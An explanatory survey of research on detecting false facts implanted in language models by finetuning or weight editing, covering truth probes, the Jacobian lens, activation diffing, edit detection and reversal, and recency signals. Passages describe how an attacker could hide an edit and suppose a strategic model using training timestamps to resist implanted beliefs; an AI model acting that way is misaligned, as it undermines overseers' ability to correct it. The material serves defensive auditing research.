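An implanted falsehood can easily pass the standard probe and fail the adversarial one. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with genuine true statements at (1, 0), genuine false ones at (−1, 0), and an implanted falsehood at (1, 0.8). The standard probe is trained only on genuine statements. It learns to use just the first number, because the second never varies, and it classifies the implanted falsehood as true. The adversarial probe is also trained on other implanted falsehoods, and it can learn to subtract twice the second number from the first. The implanted falsehood then scores −0.6, so the probe classifies it as false, while the genuine statements still score 1 and −1. The implanted falsehood matches a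 true statement on the number the standard probe uses, but the model still represents the two differently.

Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that the adversarial probe missed as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no linear probe could reliably pick them out. The experiment shows only that a direction learned from 59 other subjects, at one layer of one model, didn't work for the remaining subject. It would miss a signal specific to that one fact, as well as any signal that a linear probe can't read. Searching for a direction that separates one fact's statements from the rest wouldn't settle whether the fact is linearly indiscriminable, because with thousands of dimensions such a direction nearly always exists by chance.

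The facts from after the cutoff are again the least informative, because nothing in the model's original training data contradicted them. The three earlier events are better evidence for SDF.

A model may fail the adversarial probe even though it believes the claim. To see what one of these probes had learned, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of learned components, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the components the probe relied on concerned truth and falsehood, but others responded to "normalness", such as statistically typical text, and pushed the probe towards "true". The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe was detecting this difference in style. A model trained on documents that present 450°F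 as an astonishing discovery could represent the claim as surprising and still believe it.

Another group of components, which responded to hypothetical scenarios and pushed the probe towards "false", is harder to explain away. These components suggest that the model may represent some implanted facts as suppositions. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF could notice even harmless traces and infer that the facts attached to them were false.

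### Counting words for falsehood

A truth probe needs labelled examples, and its result depends on what those examples have in common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels, and tested it on Claude models. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, and a researcher can then check whether any of them express doubt.

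Slightly changing one number in a mid-layer activation changes the numbers in the final layer, both at the same token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by backpropagation and average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer l:

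Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer l, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and pass the result through the model's own output step:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary.

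An activation's effect in a single prompt depends heavily on what the model is doing there, so averaging over many contexts helps identify the words the activation would generally tend to bring about. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the output step directly to the mid-layer activation. This works only if all layers store information in the same format, and it tends to produce gibberish in earlier layers.

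The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that a single token can name. Gurnee and colleagues found its output noisy in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token.

Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to check whether their models treated a fact in the prompt's special tag as false. They fitted it on the original Qwen3-8B with just 24 short reasoning texts. Gurnee and colleagues report that their results were robust to varying the number of contexts. For each token and layer, Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens were on a list of falsity words. The list had 15 English words, including "wrong", "mistaken" and "bogus", and 35 Chinese ones, since Qwen's readouts mix the two languages. Their main score averages this count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

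The simplest version takes the reading at the end of the tag, as soon as the model has read the whole fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF, one fact per model | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF, one fact per model | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
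| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two readings of a false fact and almost none for a true one. After ordinary SDF, the model stopped producing these words for the fact it was taught but still produced many of them for other false facts. This is what one would expect if the model had accepted one new fact and kept its general ability to recognise false ones. The prompt-conditioned model, which had never trained on these facts, produced hardly any falsity words for either true or false facts.

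Sutradhar and Roger found a similar pattern in readings taken while the models produced answers, but these readings are harder to interpret. The original model wouldn't normally assert the false fact, so the researchers fed it an answer written by the prompt-conditioned model. They did the same for SDF models with facts those models had not learned. Some of the falsity words could therefore be a reaction to text the model would not have written itself. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues started a model's reply with words that went against its preferences, the lens produced "BUT". The readings at the end of the tag avoid this problem because no answer has begun.

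Finetuning could also have changed the model's internal format so much that a lens fitted on the original model no longer worked. To rule this out, the researchers fitted a new lens on each trained model. The difference between false and true facts at the end of the tag was still at most 0.004 for every trained model.

In another check, they put simple false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model averaged 1.46 falsity words with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models averaged at most 0.01 with the tag, as expected, but only 0.31 to 0.34 without it. So training cut the reaction to false statements in the system prompt by about four-fifths even without the tag. Part of the low score inside the tag may therefore come from a general change in how these models react to system prompts, rather than from belief in a particular fact.

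The training documents raise a similar worry, because an editing step had removed hedging and any mention of the true fact from them before training. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such documents has had a lot of practice at not producing "false" after the tag. The lens measures which words an activation tends to produce, so it might register a change in word choice as a change in belief.

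The English part of the word list also lacks "fictional", "hypothetical" and "supposedly". Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens produced "fictional" when a model appeared to recognise a test scenario. The sparse autoencoder results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may represent some implanted facts as hypotheticals. A model that represented the tagged fact as part of a story could therefore score close to zero on this list without believing the fact.

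Sutradhar and Roger also compared the readout with their two-rebuttal test on the same 80 facts. The original model, which almost never held on to a fact, had the highest falsity readout, and the two trained models, which held on about half the time, had low ones. Comparing facts within a model gave mixed results. In the model with additional reinforcement learning, facts with a higher readout survived less often (rank correlation −0.37), and the readout distinguished facts that never survived from the others with an AUC of 0.79. In the trained model without it, the correlation was 0.03 and the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The readout is therefore useful for comparing an untrained model with a trained one, but much less reliable for identifying which facts a trained model holds firmly.

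### When the probe and the lens disagree

Two seemingly conflicting results can both be correct. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified many prompted falsehoods as true. The original Qwen model was also given its false facts only in the prompt, but it responded to them with words indicating falsity.

The two studies used very different prompts. Slocum and colleagues chose theirs for its persuasiveness, while Sutradhar and Roger's tag usually held a single unsupported sentence. A model might plausibly accept a detailed, persuasive account but not a bare claim. The studies also used different models, a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 8 billion.

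The choice of facts could explain some of the gap. The standard probe gave weaker results for egregious facts, and Sutradhar and Roger's collection includes many of them, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound in air. A few blatant falsehoods can raise the average number of falsity words even if the model reacts little to plausible falsehoods.

The probe also reads the activation at a different point, after an answer to a question, whereas the lens reading in the table comes from the end of the fact itself. A model might represent a claim as wrong when the claim first appears and later represent it as the right answer for this conversation. Even a single activation can lie on the "true" side of the probe's dividing line while another part of it makes the word "false" more likely.

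This last explanation, combined with the weakness in the probe's training data, seems the most plausible. A model that represents 450°F as the expected answer, but separately retains the information that this answer is wrong, would behave as prompted models do when challenged. This is only an inference, though. Testing it would require taking both readouts from the same model, with the same prompts and at the same token positions, which neither team did.

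Even then, deciding which readout was right would require models whose beliefs are known in advance. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build such models in *Did you lie?*. They found that many existing models trained to lie didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier results from lie detectors on those models are hard to interpret. They made 13 new models with hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

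Four detectors, two of them activation probes, worked better on more capable models when the lie came from a prompt. On the 13 trained models, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that judged the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The researchers note that their method of checking the beliefs favoured this detector, because they had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

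A probe can pass every check on ordinary statements and still fail on a model that learned implanted facts through special training, which is the case where researchers most want to use it.

### Whether the answer depends on what the probe reads

Suppose a probe does track what a model treats as true. The model might still arrive at its answer by some other route, with the probe's direction merely changing alongside. The way to find out is to remove that direction and see whether the answer changes. If u is a vector of length one pointing in the probe's direction, the usual method replaces each activation h with

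h′ = h − (h·u)u

which leaves the activation with no component along u. Everything else in it stays the same.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, ran this kind of test on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. He asked each model to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and judge claims that were believed then but are now known to be false. The models called 41 to 89 percent of these claims true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". On their own, these results suggest but don't establish that the persona changed the models' answers by changing what they represented as true.

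Removing the truth directions, which were supposed to explain why the model answered like someone living in 1500, reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 percent. For example, if the persona raised the share of period falsehoods the model accepted from 5 to 65 percent, the largest reduction would lower it to about 57 percent.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing the probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect. He found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and in tests with LoRA. He concludes that the persona influences the answers mainly through some other feature at the answer position.

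The persona seems to change both the probe's reading and the answer, so the high correlation between them is unsurprising. This also fits the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that linear probes were good at detecting concepts but almost useless for steering them.

However, the test can miss a real causal role. A model may store the same information in several directions, so that removing one leaves enough information to produce the answer. Later layers may also rebuild what was removed from an earlier one. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect across at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. His results cover only linear probes and the difference that a persona makes. When a model without a persona says that Paris is the capital of France, its answer may depend much more on the truth direction.

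Studies disagree about whether probe readings change when a model plays a role. Ghosh's probe readings shifted to match the persona, while *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that prompts changed the truth representation little. The two studies used different measures and personas. Both findings are evidence against treating a model's role-played answer as a sign of belief, but only Ghosh's is also evidence against treating the probe's reading as one.

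Gurnee and colleagues have some causal evidence for the Jacobian lens. When the lens showed that a model recognised it was in a test, removing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour not otherwise seen, so the model was using at least some of what the lens reads. Sutradhar and Roger didn't run the equivalent test for falsity words, which would be to remove the directions for "false" and "wrong" from the original model and see whether it became more willing to accept the fact in the tag. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the falsity words are a by-product of the model's judgement and play no part in its answer.

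### Turning activations into sentences

Counting words from a list can only find the doubts that someone thought to put on the list. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. They train together to make the recovered activation as close to the original as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

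FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

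Training requires a description to help recover the activation, but not to be true. To test whether the model used what a description mentioned, the researchers took a description suggesting that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

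There is no independent record of what a model believes, so they checked claims about belief indirectly. Descriptions of a model suspecting it was being tested were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use, and they became rarer when the test looked more realistic.

The descriptions often contain invented details, which is their main weakness for work on implanted facts. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might include a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But a description with the correct subject, baking, and an invented temperature doesn't help determine whether the model represents 350°F or 450°F as true.

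## Traces that editing and finetuning leave inside a model

An activation is easier to interpret when compared with the same activation from before the change, because whatever the two models have in common cancels out. Researchers call this approach model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that programmers use, which let a reviewer read the 50 lines of code that changed and skip the other million.

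Someone with the original weights can tell whether a model was changed by comparing the two files number by number, but they can't tell from the altered numbers alone what the new training was about, such as cakes. Without the original, even detecting a change is hard. Some methods need both models, some need only the changed weights, and others use the activations and output probabilities that the changed model produces for a given prompt.

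Finding a trace doesn't settle what the model believes, a limit that also applied to the adversarial truth probes.

### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared finetuned models with their originals on text unrelated to the finetuning. They had to run both models, but the method makes no use of the training data. It has three steps:

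1. Run both models on the same 10,000 web texts.
2. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation from the finetuned model's.
3. Average the differences at each position.

For position j, this gives

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ in the finetuned model − hⱼ in the original model)

The calculation resembles the difference-of-means method for computing a steering vector, except that the text stays the same and the model changes. If training on baking documents affected only how a model handles baking, δ would contain little about baking, because few of the web texts mention it.

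In practice, δ contained a lot of information about the finetuning. The researchers turned it into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better than the logit lens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, and replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ. The model then continues the pattern with a word that matches the vector. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model. For a Gemma model with a billion weights that had learned the false baking facts, including the 450°F oven, the top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for art and science.

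The researchers also steered the finetuned models with δ, using the highest strength at which a grading model still rated the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model's reply began with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

The experiments covered 33 finetuned models, built from seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game. The last had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers.

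Minder and colleagues measured how much the traces reveal by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it to describe what each model's finetuning was for. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specifics, such as the individual false facts. Other agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the traces.

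| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces helped the agent far more than extra conversation with the model did, but they revealed the topic much better than the details. For example, the agent described the baking model as finetuned for "technical culinary instruction" and received a 3. That description is still useful to an auditor, who would know from it to ask the model about oven temperatures.

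The comparison doesn't need the exact model that the finetuning started from. In a test with five false facts and two chat models, the researchers instead subtracted the activations of the base model from before chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then also included everything that chat training had changed.

### Why unrelated text shows the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in a baking corpus is about baking, so a model can lower its loss on all of them by favouring baking regardless of the input. Training never penalizes it for doing the same with a news report.

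To test this, they removed the lean and measured the loss. With u as δ scaled to length one, they replaced each activation h of the finetuned model with

h′ = h − ((h − h₀)·u)u

where h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. This resets the component along δ to its original value and leaves everything else alone. On the finetuning documents, the loss rose in all three models they tested, so the lean had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, which means the lean had been making them slightly worse. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but by no more than it did for control directions. The researchers suspect that finetuning had moved this model's activations so far that putting back any part of the original was disruptive.

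Adding documents on other subjects weakened the trace, as it should if a shared subject causes it. In tests on three small models, the researchers kept 40,000 finetuning documents and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. One page of web text for every ten documents cut the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steering with δ had almost no effect. The added text also weakened the implanted facts, most of all in the Llama model.

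Slocum and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of other text, so a model trained their way should pass this audit much more easily than most of the 33 models did. Mixing removes a constant bias towards the subject, but it may not remove every trace, since their adversarial probes still picked out many implanted falsehoods.

### Checking facts one at a time

A mechanistic edit involves no corpus and may change only one fact. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef and colleagues (2024) therefore asked, for individual facts, whether a model's answer to a prompt came from pretraining or from a later edit.

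Researchers used each of four methods to edit two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They made 1,000 edits per setting and kept the ones that still worked when they reworded the prompt. Two of the methods were ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once. The other two, MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. For each fact, a simple classifier received the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained the classifier on just 126 examples, half of them edited.

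The researchers scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edits with the share of edits the detector flagged. A perfect detector scores 100, and a control classifier trained on the unedited model scored about 50. The detector scored 91 to 98 on ROME edits and 74 to 89 on MEMIT edits. Its scores were lower on the other two methods, at 54 to 81 for MEND and 62 to 76 for MALMEN.

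The model's overconfidence in the new answers made many of the edits detectable. ROME pushes the new answer's probability far above the usual level for comparable facts. MALMEN raises it only a little, and MEND also raises the probabilities for unedited facts, which makes edited and unedited facts harder to tell apart.

Checking a model with this method doesn't require the original model, and detectors that used only the output probabilities scored at least 65. But the user has to supply the facts to check and know which editing method to look for. The detector also needs examples of edited facts to learn from, which users can make by editing a related model. A detector trained on edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version, compared with 96.6 on GPT-2 XL itself. When the edited facts also came from a different dataset, scores for ROME edits were still at least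 82, but scores for MALMEN edits fell to 26 and 7 in the worse direction of transfer. The study didn't include edits made by finetuning, so it doesn't show whether the detector would work on SDF.

### Reading an edit from the weights

Someone who has no list of suspect facts can look for signs of an edit in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied single ROME edits in three models. They tried to work out where each edit was, what kind of fact it changed and what the new answer was, and then to undo it.

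ROME adds a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. In the two GPT models, more than 80 percent of these rows point the same way, so the edit pulls most rows of the edited matrix towards a common direction and makes them more alike. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. In a real model, the edited matrix stands out from the same matrix in other layers, so one can detect the edit without having the original.

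In Llama 3, about half the rows move one way and half the other. Some pairs of rows become more alike and others less, the average hardly changes, and the edit doesn't show up. (Long series of edits leave a cruder sign, because the edited matrices keep growing.)

The researchers trained a classifier on compressed versions of edited matrices to identify which kind of relation an edit had changed, such as who holds an office or where something is. To recover the new answer, they finetuned a copy of the original model so that, with an edited matrix in place, it would output that answer when given five meaningless tokens. If this worked on the cake edit, the model would output "450°F" without any prompt about cakes.

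| Model | Edited layer visible from row similarity | Relation identified, out of 30 | New answer recovered | Original output restored, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 65% | 99% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | Yes | 57% | 99% | 80% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | No | 27% | over 97% | 80% |

Guessing would identify the relation about 3.6 percent of the time. The new answer was much easier to recover, even for relations that were absent from training. The researchers think this is because the edit is too strong, making the new answer likely whatever the prompt, as soon as the edited matrix is in the model. The experiment assumes access to the original model, and anyone with that access could undo the edit by copying the old matrix back, so recovering the answer is mainly useful for finding out what the editor wanted the model to say.

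The edit can be reversed using only the edited matrix. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so most of it should be in the largest few components, and the method drops those. Dropping the single largest component restored the original output for 87 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL, but for only 32 percent in GPT-J and 5 percent in Llama 3. In Llama 3, it took dropping the 15 largest components to reach 80 percent, and 6 percent of edits still survived. Dropping a component also removes anything else it stored.

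### What remains of the old fact

These reversals may work because the old answer survives in parts of the model that the edit never changed. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact but leave it in place.

The researchers looked for a single set of weights that every edit depends on. They trained a mask, which is a table with a one or a zero for each weight in the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry sets some of the weights to zero. They trained this one mask on 3,000 edits at once to make the old answer more likely than the new one, while removing few weights and otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. Then they applied it to 1,700 new edits.

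Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the mask made the original answer more likely than the edited one for 68 to 82 percent of the new ROME edits and 70 to 78 percent of the new MEMIT edits. Without the mask, the share was close to zero in nearly every case. The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in a single matrix. The model's top prediction also matched the original model's for 60 to 78 percent of the edits, which is a stricter test because the original answer can be more likely than the edited one while both are improbable.

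A mask trained on other facts can't contain the old answers to these, so the answers must still have been in the model. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, which suggests that edits rely on the masked weights to work. They conclude from their analysis of GPT-2 XL and Llama that the edited block adds an exaggerated signal to the residual stream, and that later attention layers give this signal too much weight. As a result, the old fact doesn't reach the output, even though other feed-forward blocks still supply it.

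A model that gives the old answer under pressure could have relearned it from context or kept it all along. For these two editing methods, the evidence now favours the view that the model kept it. The same may be true of SDF, as the gravity results suggested, but no one has shown that a similar mask exists for SDF, which changes many matrices at once.

Results from Holmov and colleagues also suggest that the confidence-based detector may work less well on some models. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the average probability of the model's answer from 0.045 for the original fact to 0.87 for the edited one. In Llama 3.2, the average rose eightfold, but only to about 0.0002, so a detector that relies on unusually confident answers would have a much weaker signal. *Has this Fact been Edited?* covered only the two GPT models.

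### When the model learned something

A recently implanted fact might also be detectable from when the model learned it. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether activations contain information about when a model learned about something.

They took question-and-answer pairs about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and finetuned the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on one group after another. They then asked the model a question about each alias that it had not seen in training, such as what the alias means, and recorded the activation at the last token. The average activations for the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. In four runs with different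 data, the lines were roughly parallel.

A linear probe classified people as coming from the first or the last stage with over 90 percent accuracy when tested only on people left out of its training. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without finetuning, or mixed all six groups together from the start.

The direction mostly reflects how recently the model saw the data. Repeating one group as a seventh stage moved its average to the "most recent" end. Training a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it further in that direction. Recency doesn't explain the whole effect, however. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, the model had seen every group equally recently, but the probe still separated the first from the last about 63 percent of the time.

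Models can learn to report this information themselves. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model finetuned in two stages and trained it to say which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment shows that the model can access the information, but not whether models use it without such training.

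A model's greater confidence about what it learned last seems to account for a small part of the signal, and the rest has no explanation yet. The researchers tested this explanation, and whether activations for recent material are larger, using 13 statistics. Six described the activation, such as its length and largest value, and seven described the logits, such as how spread out the predictions were. They discarded examples until the two stages matched on every combination of the six activation statistics, trained a new probe, and compared it with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. Then they did the same for the seven logit statistics. Matching on these statistics made a clear difference at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on measures based on 20 sampled continuations, which capture confidence over more than one token, lowered accuracy by a few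 points at most of the positions.

One of the less striking experiments may matter most for implanted facts. The researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each, then tested whether a probe could identify which stage a question came from. The probe was only about 60 percent accurate, and the signal vanished after mixed training. The cake fact is closer to this case than to the main one, because cakes appear throughout pretraining and only the claim about 450°F is new. It should be much easier to tell when a model learned about an invented person or company than when it learned a false claim about a familiar subject.

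The researchers ask whether a model that found one implanted belief could use the timestamp to find others from the same training run. If so, both the model and the auditor could use the trace, and a sufficiently strategic model might use it to resist the change. The researchers suggest looking for ways to make an implanted belief look old.

### Comparing neurons before and after

Averages and probes look for directions in the whole activation vector. Researchers have mostly avoided reading individual neurons instead, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons look much simpler when judged by what they add to the residual stream. Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes a single number and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. For example, one neuron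 in a Llama model responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

If a neuron's output keeps its meaning through finetuning, an auditor can find the neurons that changed most and examine what they contribute. The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), does this with models trained to have hidden behaviours. The comparison needs both the finetuned model and its original, but no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. They also report that most of the unlearning methods they tested, which aim to make a model forget something, appeared to hide the knowledge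 rather than remove it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes a blind audit of 68 finetuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40 percent of audits when it could only read the model's output. The rate rose to 61 percent when it could also steer the model along the directions that finetuning had changed most, and to 75 percent when it also had neuron readings.

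One of the models had learned to bring up Israeli food only from 2027 onwards. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the output, but the auditor with neuron readings found it all three times. However, steering along the changed directions accounts for more of the overall gain than the neuron readings do. The percentages also cover only models with a hidden behaviour, so they measure how well an auditor can tell what changed, but not how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

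### From narrow finetuning to ordinary training

Nearly all of these experiments use models changed in one specific way. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and aims at once, so under the overfitting explanation, it should leave no single readable theme. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues found that chat training left little or no detectable trace in their activation differences. Models that can process images and had been further trained for a specialised field were in between, with weaker but partly readable traces.

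Researchers often test auditing tools on narrowly finetuned models, so a tool may look impressive only because it finds the constant bias. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training test models, as long as the model still learns what it is supposed to learn.

Artificial changes are less of a limitation for detecting deliberate tampering, because an attacker who plants one false fact in a public model would make a narrow change and might well use ROME. But the attacker could also make the change harder to detect by mixing in web text, which is easy, or by using MALMEN, which leaves a fainter mark than ROME. The published detection rates come from edits that nobody had tried to hide, so they probably overstate how often a careful attacker would be caught.

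The recency signal has a better chance of carrying over. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that if finetuning had created the direction, the direction should have differed between runs, so the parallel lines suggest that it already existed in the pretrained model. The direction between the last two stages also put the four earlier stages in the right order, so a short finetuning run might help researchers learn about the order of the pretraining data. However, their largest model had 8 billion weights, and they have not yet tried this on facts learned in pretraining.

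## Gradients as evidence that a model has met a text before

Activations can reveal roughly when a model learned something during finetuning. Copyright holders, and researchers who suspect that test questions leaked into a training set, want to know whether the model trained on a particular text at all. Many developers keep their training data private, so the evidence has to come from the model. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's outputs or internals whether it trained on a given text. Texts the model trained on are called members, and all others are called non-members.

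Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss is the obvious sign of membership, meaning that a text was in the training data. A small gradient may be another sign, because training adjusts the weights until further training on those texts would change them little. *ImpMIA* (2025) traces this idea to Nasr and colleagues (2019), who found that gradient size was the most informative sign of membership inside a model.

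### Why familiar text gives small gradients

Let z = Wh be the logits at one position, where h is the final vector and W the output matrix, and let p be the softmax probabilities. If c is the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is

ℓ = −log p(c) = −z(c) + log Σ exp z(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Raising the logit z(c) lowers the first term at a rate of 1. Raising any logit z(v) increases the second term at a rate of exp z(v) divided by the sum, which is just the probability p(v). Adding the two rates gives

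∂ℓ/∂z(v) = p(v) − y(v)

where y(v) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, base a membership test on this formula. Since each logit is a sum of entries of h multiplied by entries of W, the gradient for the output matrix is the outer product of p − y and h, a table with (p(v) − y(v)) · h(k) in row v and column k. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the product of two lengths:

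‖∂ℓ/∂W‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖

Suppose h has length 50 and the model gives all the remaining probability to one wrong token.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Length of p − y | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 70 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.41 | 71 |

The gradient at the well-predicted token is a tenth as large as at the token with probability 0.01. Lowering the probability further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, doubles the loss but barely changes the gradient. Spreading the remaining probability over many wrong tokens would shorten p − y, but its length would never fall below 1 − p(c). The loss at a token therefore determines the length of p − y to within a factor of 1.41.

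At the output matrix, gradient size carries largely the same information as the loss. Kwak and Kim's test uses something the loss leaves out, how strongly the model favoured a wrong token. It compares the log probability of the actual token with that of the model's top guess and averages the difference over the worst stretches of the text. On web pages from the Pile, a large public training set, the test reached AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52 for Pythia models that had trained on the Pile, compared with 0.50 to 0.51 for the loss alone.

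Gradients deeper in the model can carry more information beyond the loss. For each token, a weight matrix's gradient is again an outer product, this time of the matrix's input and an error vector that backpropagation computes from p − y. The error shrinks when p − y does, but the text also affects how much the error grows or shrinks during backpropagation. The gradient for a whole text is the average of its tokens' gradients, which may add up or cancel. Two texts with the same loss can therefore have gradients that differ in size and in where in the model they are largest. Anyone who proposes a gradient measure needs to show that this extra information is related to exposure.

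Early results were not encouraging. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that using gradient size raised the overall AUC but did no better than the model's confidence at low false-positive rates. Those are the rates that matter for an accusation of copying, where a test must almost never flag a text the model didn't train on. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) tested three measures of size on two kinds of gradient in the Pythia models. Of the six combinations, only the largest single entry of the gradient with respect to the input vectors worked. All three measures failed on the gradient with respect to the weights, which is the one that training drives towards zero.

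### Gradient Deviation Scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, use the shape of the gradient as well as its size. They first finetuned LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar books and recorded how the updates changed over seven passes through the text. The updates became smaller, more of them fell close to zero, and the positions of the largest ones settled down. Their detector, Gradient Deviation Scores, tests a text for similar signs:

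1. Attach untrained LoRA matrices to seven weight matrices in each layer. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix, with B starting at zero and A at random values.
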